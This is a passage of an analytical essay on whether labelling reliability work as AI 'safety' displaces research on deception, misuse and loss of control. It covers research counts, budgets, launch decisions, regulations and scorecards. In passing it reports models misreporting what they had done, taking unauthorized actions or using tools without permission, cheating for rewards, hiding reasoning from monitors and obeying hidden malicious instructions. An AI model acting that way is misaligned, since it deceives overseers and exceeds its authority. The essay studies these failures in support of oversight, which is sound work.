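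This is a good explanation of why companies might neglect power-seeking, but it doesn't show that work on human feedback displaced research on it. A company with no commercial reason to study power-seeking might have published the same three papers even if it had never worked on human feedback.

### What happens if reliability is counted separately?

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) argues that AI safety research ignores harm to Black people. Silva needed a strict definition of safety to test this, so general improvements in reliability did not count. AI models classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts, putting truthfulness and reliability in a separate class from safety.

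The definition makes a large difference. Silva took 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety under a broader definition, and sorted them again:

| New class | Share of the 1,882 "safety" papers |
|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32% |
| Reliability and explanation | 31% |
| Safety | 27% |
| Ethics | 10% |

About 580 of these "safety" papers were about reliability or explanation, and only about 510 met the stricter definition of safety. Someone who read the broad total as research on dangerous or misaligned models would overestimate the amount of that research by a factor of nearly four. This is good evidence that a broad label can mislead, but it doesn't show that the 580 papers replaced any others.

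Safety research by the strict definition grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 percent of accepted papers to 6.4 percent. That growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that reliability has crowded safety research out of the conferences. Silva doesn't report yearly figures for reliability, so we can't tell which grew faster.

The growth was mostly in a few subjects. Interpretability, red teaming and alignment training made up 72 percent of the 2,182 safety papers. There were 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on evaluating dangerous capabilities, two on control and one on biological risk. These 28 papers were 1.3 percent of the total.

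The figure of 1.3 percent understates work on the graver risks. Red teaming accounts for 422 papers, and much of that work is about stopping people from misusing a model. Another 113 papers were about supervising AI that is hard for people to check, and 18 were about monitoring. Adding those two groups to the papers on control, scheming and deception gives 147, or about 7 percent. Interpretability might also help expose a deceptive model one day.

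Only 14 papers in six years covered scheming and deception, while 30 times as many covered red teaming. Concern about reliability can't easily explain that difference, because it would presumably have held back both. Ease of measurement is a better explanation. About 94 percent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, and a computer can count successful jailbreaks much more easily than it can tell whether a model meant to mislead someone.

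These small counts are uncertain. One of the paper's authors reviewed cases where a second AI model disagreed with the first about a label, and agreed with the original label 73 percent of the time. Those were the hardest cases, so overall accuracy should be higher, but a few mistakes could double the number of papers on control.

### Has research moved towards reliability?

The evidence that safety research has moved towards reliability is stronger than the evidence that work on misuse, deception and loss of control has shrunk. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in papers from the main machine-learning and language conferences. Safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 (9 percent of the total) to more than 2,000 in 2025 (12 percent). The most common subjects were "information hazards", which mainly means factuality, and discrimination and hate speech. Malicious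 use came third, with substantially fewer papers.

The information hazards category mixes reliability with misuse, because its search terms included "factual" and "truthful" as well as "disinformation" and "fake news". It counts research on chatbots that get dates wrong together with research on propagandists who use chatbots to write lies. The study had no category for deception by models or for loss of control. There were also too many papers to check by hand, so the figures are best read as rough trends.

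Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why some risks get more attention than others, and say that the list relies heavily on their own perception:

- Companies have to obey the law.
- They want products that customers trust.
- Some harms are easier to see than others.
- Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress.
- Academics follow the industry's lead.

The point about trust is close to what critics of enterprise framing say, because fewer hallucinations make a product more trustworthy. But Chalkidis and Søgaard use it to explain why so few people study chatbot addiction and the loss of skills among chatbot users. In developers' own documents, they found that attention to cyberattacks and weapons had grown over the previous two years, so companies became more interested in misuse while they were still working on factuality.

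In several of these studies, the researchers began with a subject they thought was neglected and found that it was. The subject was products in use for Strauss and colleagues, racial harm for Silva, and addiction and lost skills for Chalkidis and Søgaard. They may all be right, but almost any subject looks neglected when it is a small part of a very large field, so a low percentage is weak evidence that another subject has crowded it out.

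Yearly counts are more informative. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) classified by subject all 144 papers in the proceedings of TrustNLP, an annual workshop on trustworthy language technology. A paper could count towards more than one subject.

| Subject | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |
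| Robustness and attacks | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Machine ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The number of papers on truthfulness grew faster than the number on any other subject. Between 2023 and 2025 it more than doubled, while ethics and safety stayed at three papers a year. Those years alone might suggest crowding out, but in 2026 the number of ethics and safety papers tripled and the number on truthfulness fell by one. The workshop had grown from 8 papers to 41, so it had room for both subjects.

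Nine papers at one workshop can't establish a trend in either direction. Labellers also disagree most about the subjects that matter most here. Gupta and colleagues compared a human's labels with those of two AI models, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on fairness was about 0.9 with the better model, but agreement on ethics and safety was only about 0.5 with either model. Truthfulness was the next most disputed subject, at about 0.65. Labellers often can't tell safety from reliability, which makes it hard to measure whether research has moved from one to the other.

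### Research that never becomes a paper

All these studies count publications, but companies don't publish all their research. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for not publishing. A technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and a company may not want to share it with competitors. Attackers may learn what to try next from a paper on resisting attacks. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend a month writing up their work.

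Companies have a particular reason to withhold research on misuse, because it could help attackers, so the published record probably understates that work. They could also withhold research on hallucination for commercial reasons, and nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a Financial Times report that the company was holding research back to keep its competitive edge. If a company publishes fewer papers on deception, it might have cut the work or might only have stopped publishing it.

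The counts also leave out some documents that companies publish. Strauss and colleagues excluded Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, and Silva excluded industry reports and preprints. A document like Google's long report on Gemini 4 Argon would add nothing to Silva's total, while an eight-page conference paper would add one. Each paper also counts once, whether it took a student a summer or a large team a year.

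Most of the data are also getting old. Delaney and colleagues' data end in July 2024, Strauss and colleagues' in March 2025, and the large conference counts at the end of 2025. Most of the recent work on agents that cheat or get around restrictions came later.

Companies seem to publish more about accuracy than universities do, and papers on deception and control are scarce. No study links the two facts or tests whether the word "safety" contributed to either. The word would matter only if it changed someone's decision. For example, a manager might count a hallucination project towards the year's safety work, decide that the company had done enough, and turn down a proposal to study deception. That proposal would never become a paper, so counting papers would not reveal the loss.

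## How does the wording affect safety teams' budgets, staff and release decisions?

The wording could affect budgets, staff and release decisions, but there is no clear public case of a company cutting work on deception or misuse because it had counted reliability as safety. There is better evidence that safety teams lose computing power and time to the race to build and launch stronger models. The wording could still influence decisions through launch rules, staff targets, job titles, customers' spending and grants, though each of these routes is partly documented and partly conjecture.

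### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to "superalignment" over the next four years. This was its name for research on aligning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the new team. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never came close to receiving the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

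Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team and spread its members across other research groups, and its board set up a safety and security committee. Leike joined Anthropic to do similar work.

Superalignment is hard to confuse with politeness or accuracy, but the precise label did not protect this budget. Leike complained that products came first, which can happen whatever a company calls its safety work. The promised amount was also a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so it would be only 2 percent of the company's total if that total later grew tenfold.

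### What can stop a launch?

A definition of safety affects release decisions most directly through launch gates, the conditions a model must meet before release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests had looked good and users in a trial had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI said its safety review would in future treat "hallucination, deception, reliability, and personality" as possible reasons to block a launch.

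That launch rule adopts enterprise framing, and it is probably an improvement. If each fault can block a launch by itself, adding hallucination to the list doesn't weaken the check for deception. The rule would become dangerous if reviewers weighed the faults against each other, because a large drop in hallucination could then offset a small rise in deception.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch by October 2026, suggests that deception can still block a release. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model wrote better than earlier ones and finished more hard tasks without help, but was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

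Zeff, who interviewed OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, writes that the model "wasn't reliable enough to safely release". The wording mixes reliability with safety, but the faults that stopped the launch were deception and overreach. The model would probably have passed a release review based only on product measures, since it was better at finishing its work.

The exact wording of a release criterion can matter too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of an earlier Astra model in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. A change to that threshold could affect a release much more than a change to the headings in a model card.

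A forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). In a chapter on risks from advanced AI, the report lists a set of tests for factual accuracy alongside work on cyberattacks. So accuracy is part of Google's risk research, but including the tests in that list doesn't mean that poor results can block a release.

These cases show that a gate can stop a release. It is conjecture that a good score for tone or accuracy has ever led reviewers to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

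### Targets and job titles

Targets could matter more than release gates because they influence what staff do all year. Suppose a company tells its safety team to cut "safety failures" by 20 percent, and the team's tests find 1,000 hallucinations and ten cases of deception. Preventing 300 of the hallucinations would meet the target. Preventing every case of deception would reduce the total by only about 1 percent, so a manager whose bonus depended on the target would have little reason to work on deception.

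Companies do tie rewards to words like these. In 2024, after serious breaches by foreign hackers, Microsoft tied part of its top executives' pay to progress in "security". But AI developers publish little about how they reward safety staff, so it is a guess that any team works to a target like the one above.

Anthropic used targets in 2026 to keep people on security work. After its models took unauthorized actions during tests, it reassigned about 150 product engineers and required each team to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). That total has the same weakness as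 a count of factual errors, because a trivial flaw counts as much as one that would let someone steal a model.

Accounts of the 150 engineers also show how hard it is to count safety staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved them to "security work" starting in April, while Axios reports that they went to the "security, reliability and privacy teams". If they split evenly among the three, only 50 would have joined the security team. "Reliability" may have yet another meaning here, since engineers often use it for keeping a service running, which has little to do with whether a chatbot invents refund rules.

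Reliability and security both gained staff, however the staff were split between them. Anthropic's product teams stopped developing new features, and some researchers who normally work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) switched to safeguards and security. This is the reverse of what a simple crowding-out theory predicts, because the time came from features and model-building.

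The effects of changing reporting lines are harder to judge. When OpenAI spread the superalignment researchers across other groups, the researchers may have gained influence over more projects, but they may also have lost the only manager whose job was to request computing power for them. The reorganization is documented, but its effect on their research is conjecture.

### What do the people inside complain about?

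The people who write safety reports ought to notice if mislabelled work were taking resources from research on graver risks. David Robinson wrote these reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left the company in October 2026 after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He published his reasons in the Atlantic.

Robinson complained mainly about speed. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He also objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's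 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson's remedy would involve a good deal of reliability engineering. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Nuclear engineers have to care how reliable these safeguards are, because a backup that often fails is little use. The reliability of safeguards is a much narrower concern than how reliably a chatbot follows instructions about word counts.

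Other staff have similar fears. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. They worried about models that cheat to earn rewards in training and hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

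Worried employees have more reason to call a reporter, so anonymous sources are not a random sample of staff. The sources' accounts are still useful evidence of what they think is going wrong. They describe a conflict between safety and profit, and they don't seem to confuse hallucination with deception.

Mills also describes a possible future in which the companies keep their strongest models internal and sell more limited products. A buyer could then have excellent safety scores for the product and know nothing about the internal model that frightened the company's staff. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

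### Anthropic's decision to wait

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had caused the delay. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial sacrifice because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

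Anthropic changed other priorities at the same time, according to Constantin's report on the delay:

- It paused general release of new frontier models until its filters for misuse improve, which pushed back some launches.
- It had already reassigned dozens of technical employees who used to make its models more capable, giving them work on alignment, security or safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders.
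- It began waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models.

These decisions are the best evidence against a strong version of the crowding-out thesis. Anthropic's executives have described reliability and safety as nearly inseparable, yet the company gave up time and staff for work on misuse and control. A broad definition of safety evidently doesn't prevent a company from acting on the graver risks.

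Anthropic might still have made these decisions sooner if fewer people had been working on product quality. But the staff it moved in November came from teams that make models more capable, so capability research was the more obvious competing use of their time.

It is also unclear how much the delay will achieve. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the response, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, far less than the six weeks set aside for safety.

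### Could outside evaluators find out?

Outsiders usually see a finished safety report but not the argument that preceded it, though that may be changing. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

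In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators could learn things that counting published papers can't show, such as whether reviewers had traded off a deception score against an accuracy score, or whether a manager had rejected a proposal because the year's "safety" target was already met. It is uncertain whether they will look. An evaluator whose scope covers only a model's behaviour might never see a staffing plan, so the wording of the agreements that define that scope could matter more than the wording of a model card.

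### Following the money

Security companies have spent heavily on firms that test AI systems or put guardrails around them. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024 for an undisclosed price, and at least five more purchases followed in 2025. F5 announced the price of its purchase, and the other prices are approximate figures from press reports.

| Buyer | Firm it bought | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million |
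| Check Point | Lakera | $300 million |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | $250 million |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million |

The five add up to about $1.6 billion, while funding for work on catastrophic risk was much smaller. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million over five months in 2025 for technical research on AI safety. The British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024.

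A company's purchase price and a research budget measure different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that the market values guardrails far more than human survival. A buyer pays for the profits a company might make over many years, while a grant pays for work. Suppose a guardrail firm spends $15 million a year on its staff and sells for $300 million, and a foundation gives $15 million a year to researchers studying deception. The purchase is 20 times as large as the annual grant, but the two groups do about the same amount of work each year.

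Neither sum includes most of what AI developers spend on their own safety staff and computing power. The firms in the table mainly protect AI systems from attackers, for example by detecting hidden instructions or leaks of private data, so their prices are weak evidence of how much customers will pay to avoid hallucinations. The two sums also overlap in purpose, since Open Philanthropy's call for proposals included research on jailbreaks, which the guardrail firms also study.

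Businesses pay for checks that protect their own systems. They have less reason to pay for research that mainly protects strangers, or for tests of a model that only its developer uses. But purchases like Cisco's acquisition of Robust Intelligence don't show that one kind of work displaced the other, because Cisco's shareholders would very probably not have given the money to researchers studying deception if the company hadn't been for sale.

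Funders that use a broad label could do more damage because they choose between proposals. In 2023 Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation jointly funded a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. That title could attract work on a self-driving car that has trouble in fog as well as work on a model that deceives its developers. Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers may also describe capability work as safety work to win grants. We would need to see the applications that funders rejected to know how many better proposals lost out.

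### Two institutes change their names

In 2025, Britain and the United States both took "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes. Britain replaced it with "security", and the United States with "standards and innovation". Neither change concerned reliability, but together they provide a rough test of whether renaming an institute changes its work.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
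| New name | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025) |
| What changed in the remit | No focus on bias or free speech; a new team on criminal misuse | Emphasis on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; opposition to burdensome foreign regulation |
| Grants | £5 million fund in March; £15 million for alignment research in July | No new grants with the announcement |
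| Later tests | Misuse, cheating and unauthorized actions | Security, performance and political content of Chinese models |

Peter Kyle, the British minister who announced the change, said that the institute's work "won't change". He was largely right about its work on the graver risks. The institute kept studying cheating and other faults that can occur without an attacker. Its £15 million Alignment Project, started with other funders, pays for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

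Britain's institute dropped its work on bias and free speech because the government specifically told it to. It kept its work on loss of control, although the new name fits that work poorly. The written remit seems to have mattered much more than the name.

The American change went further. In March 2025, three months before the institute was renamed CAISI, WIRED reported that it had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its research partners and had added a priority on reducing "ideological bias". When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new remit was to serve as the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and to assess both American and foreign AI systems.

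CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September reflected both the old priorities and the new ones. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. That test would fit the mission of an institute with "safety" in its name. But CAISI also compared the models' cost and performance, and measured how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Those additions suit an agency that is supposed to promote American industry.

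Even so, the word probably didn't cause the American changes. A new administration wanted different work and chose a name to match. It had begun rewriting the institute's instructions before it changed the name.

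## How can reliability and safety be reported separately?

A company can report reliability and safety separately by naming the harm each safety test would help prevent. If nobody can name a harm, the test belongs under product quality. Regulators and standards writers have already made several distinctions of this kind, and each leaves something out.

### Where existing rules draw the line

NIST, the US standards agency, separates reliability from safety in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "valid and reliable" and "safe" as two of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST's definition of reliability is almost the same as Electropedia's. It considers a system safe if using it under set conditions doesn't endanger human life, health, property or the environment.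 A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a film is therefore unreliable but safe.

NIST still treats reliability as essential, calling validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness. It also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is a good reason not to average the seven characteristics into one score. The framework is weaker on more serious risks. None of the seven headings is about deception, and misuse comes up under "secure and resilient", which a busy reader might take to refer only to hacking. NIST is now revising the framework.

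NIST's later profile for generative AI lists reliability and safety risks together. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), the profile names 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including "confabulation" (NIST's word for hallucination) and access to information about weapons. A company that works through the list is unlikely to forget either, but it could address only the nine easiest risks and report that it had covered three-quarters of the list.

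The European Union's arrangement is neater. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to meet some of their duties under the AI Act. The chapter is for the most advanced models only, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. Each company that signs has to assess four risks:

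- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Companies must also look for "systemic" risks that aren't on the list. An appendix includes hallucination and "lack of performance reliability" among the possible sources of these risks. A company would therefore discuss hallucination only where it could contribute to large-scale harm, for example if a model might give power grid operators made-up readings. This keeps the connection between unreliability and danger without counting every wrong date as a safety failure. The company must also judge each risk acceptable on its own, as well as the overall risk, so better results on manipulation can't make up for worse ones on cyberattacks.

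The code misses smaller harms. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people might not count as a systemic risk, because such a risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market.

The AI Act deals with some of those harms through separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack. Accuracy and robustness are reliability properties, but the Act makes them a legal duty where errors are likely to hurt someone. That fits the Act's definition of risk, which matches the one in the ISO/IEC guide. The AI Standards Hub points out that the methods for making a product work as intended may differ from those for preventing harm, so a company may need both. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that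 an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### California's narrow definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI, addresses catastrophic risks, so a developer could not comply with it by making a chatbot more polite. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

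Developers have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognizes four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and this kills or injures someone;
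- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The last of these doesn't require anyone to get hurt, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

These definitions make safetywashing difficult, but they also exclude some serious harms. If a chatbot's invented drug doses killed 60 patients, that wouldn't be a catastrophic risk under the law, because inventing a dose isn't one of the three things it lists. Near misses are mostly excluded too. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. If an agent ignored an order to stop but hurt nobody, the incident would usually go unreported, although safety engineers would want to study it. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics also think the definition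 of catastrophic risk leaves out important issues. The definitions matter outside California because New York's governor credited the law as the basis for her own state's.

The law also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. A company that called its new model "safer" because it hallucinated less might well escape this rule by saying it had never mentioned catastrophic risk.

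### A standard that uses both words

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, has separate headings for safety and reliability but divides failures between them oddly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched the standard in 2025. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* (2026) sets out the January 2026 version, which has 49 controls under six headings. The 12 safety controls cover offensive content and high-risk advice, but also angry responses and unwanted talk about politics. The four reliability controls cover hallucinations and agents that use tools without authorization. Cyberattacks and weapons come under "society", which has only two controls.

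Under these headings, a chatbot that is rude to a customer has a safety problem, while an agent that deletes a live database against instructions has a reliability problem. A safety engineer would probably classify them the other way around. This may be because the safety controls also have a commercial purpose. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes them as partly for "protecting brand reputation". Hallucination also appears under both headings, as myctrl.tools' *Define AI risk taxonomy* reproduces a safety control that requires companies to classify hallucinated outputs along with harmful ones.

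The standard's advantage is that outsiders test real products. Sigman (2026) explains in *What is AIUC-1?* that the standard assesses a specific agent in use, whereas the better-known ISO 42001 covers how a whole organization manages AI. Independent testers have to check for hallucinations and unauthorized tool use at least every three months, but neither of the "society" controls requires such a test. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society headings, because a company can sometimes satisfy those controls with documents alone.

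Zeltser is also concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if the agents they certified went wrong. This gives AIUC a real incentive, but probably a stronger one to prevent customers' insured losses than to prevent harm to strangers.

In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint certification. They call it a review of "business risk" (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). "Business risk" is a much better name than "safety" for a mixture of rudeness, data leaks and invented refunds.

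The four schemes would classify the same failures differently:

| | Invented facts | Help with weapons | An agent that exceeds its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Valid and reliable | Secure and resilient | Safe |
| EU code | A possible source of systemic risk | A systemic risk | A systemic risk if people can't reliably direct or stop the model |
| California's SB 53 | No category | A catastrophic risk, above the law's thresholds | Usually reportable only if someone dies or is injured |
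| AIUC-1 | Reliability, and partly safety | Society | Reliability and security |

### Putting safety inside reliability

Rabanser and colleagues openly treat safety as one of four dimensions of an agent's reliability. They say they use "safety" narrowly, to mean limits on the damage an agent does when it fails at legitimate work. They don't test deliberate attacks or alignment. A careful reader therefore won't mistake their safety score for evidence about misuse or deception.

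Ten of their twelve metrics measure the other three dimensions, and one of these, "outcome consistency", shows why safety needs its own score. To measure it, they run each task several times, calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the results over all tasks.

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks five times each, and both succeed in 60 percent of their runs. Agent P solves the same six tasks every time and fails the other four. Its success rate on each task is either 1 or 0, so its consistency score is a perfect 1. Agent Q solves each task in three runs out of five, so its score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. P is much easier to manage, because a company can stop giving it the four tasks it can't do. But if P wiped a customer's records every time it failed, its consistency score would still be 1, and only the safety metrics would show the damage.

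The dimensions have also improved at different speeds. Over 24 months of model releases, Rabanser and colleagues found noticeable gains in safety and calibration but little improvement in consistency. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A single combined score would hide these differences. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into full use, and warn that a good reliability score could be used to justify launching too early.

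Their safety score still includes some ordinary business mistakes. In the airline test, it covers unauthorized changes, wrong transaction amounts, failure to verify a customer's identity, and letting customers bypass the airline's policies. Overcharging someone by $5 is therefore a safety violation, though it can be rated minor on the severity scale. The score also relies on a language model's judgments, which may be wrong.

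Pan and colleagues build on this work and add two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. Of the two, governability is more closely related to loss of control. But as "reliability" covers more dimensions, people learn less from hearing that an agent is reliable.

### How a safety case forces the author to name the harm

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, so its author has to start by saying who might get hurt and how, which a list of scores can leave vague. If an online shop wants an AI agent to answer questions about orders, for example, one danger is that a stalker poses as a customer and asks where the next parcel is going.

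| Part of the case | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| Use | Answering customers' questions about their orders |
| Harm | An impostor obtains a customer's home address |
| Acceptable limit | No more than one case a year |
| Evidence | Testers posed as customers 3,000 times and never got an address |
| Assumption | Impostors will make about 500 attempts a year |

With no successes in 3,000 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. This follows the usual rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of trials to get an upper limit with 95 percent confidence. At 500 attempts a year, that means at most one leaked address every two years, which is within the shop's limit. If attempts rose to 5,000 a year, there could be five leaks a year, and the case would fail.

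Suppose the shop's supplier also reports that the agent follows instructions 94 percent of the time. This figure isn't evidence of safety, because an agent that follows instructions closely might be more likely to hand over the address when an impostor asks. The supplier would have to measure something else, such as how often the agent checks who it is talking to.

A safety case can still be wrong. Testers may be less persistent than a real stalker, in which case their 3,000 failed attempts are weaker evidence than they seem. Whoever writes the case also chooses which harms to include, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to overlook some. Someone outside the company should therefore look for flaws in the case.

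The EU code requires something similar for systemic risks. Before releasing a model, a company must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, including its margin of safety. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In the shop's case, a tenfold rise in attempts would be one such condition.

### Re-sorting a scorecard

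Most buyers will get a scorecard instead of a safety case. Suppose the supplier advertises its agent with an "AI safety score" of 92, the average of its scores on eight tests. The shop's manager sorts the tests under four headings and marks a test "double" if it belongs under more than one.

| Test | Score | Product quality | Content policy | Misuse | Deception or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
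| Factual accuracy | 92 | Yes | | | |
| Groundedness | 95 | Yes | | | |
| Tone | 97 | Yes | | | |
| Instruction following | 94 | Yes | | | |
| Answering harmless borderline questions | 93 | Yes | | | |
| Avoiding hateful and sexual content | 98 | | Yes | | |
| Refusing harmful requests | 90 | | Double | Double | |
| Putting the shop's rules above the customer's | 77 | Double | | Double | |
| **Number of tests** | | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

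Five of the eight tests measure only product quality, and they average 94.2. The other three average 88.3. The lowest score, 77, is on one of the two tests related to misuse.

The double entries need to be split. Suppose the supplier tested refusals with 1,000 requests, 900 for insults and 100 for help with fraud. An agent that refused 890 of the insult requests and only 10 of the fraud requests would score 90 percent. So would an agent that refused 800 of the insult requests and all 100 fraud requests. The shop would much prefer the second agent, but it can't tell from the score which one it is buying. The 77 has the same problem, because it doesn't show whether customers talked the agent into praising a competitor or into revealing someone's address.

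The empty column is harder to interpret. The supplier may not have run any tests for deception or loss of control, or it may have run some and kept the results to itself. It may also have decided that an agent with so little access couldn't do much damage. The reason should appear on the scorecard, because a missing test doesn't change the average and most readers won't notice it's missing.

A different buyer might sort the tests differently, because whether a failure is a safety problem depends on the harm it could do in that buyer's work. For a pharmacy, wrong answers about doses would be a safety problem. The pharmacist should ask for a separate score on dose questions, since an overall accuracy of 92 percent could hide a poor result on them.

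The shop's manager can then ask the supplier:

- When the agent failed to refuse a harmful request, what had the person asked for?
- Which of our rules could a customer talk it out of?
- When it can't finish a job, how often does it claim that it has?
- Does it stop partway through a task when someone tells it to, with the same access to our systems that we would give it?
- What was the most damaging thing it did in testing, and could anyone have undone it?
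- Who ran each test, on which version of the agent, and with which guardrails switched on?

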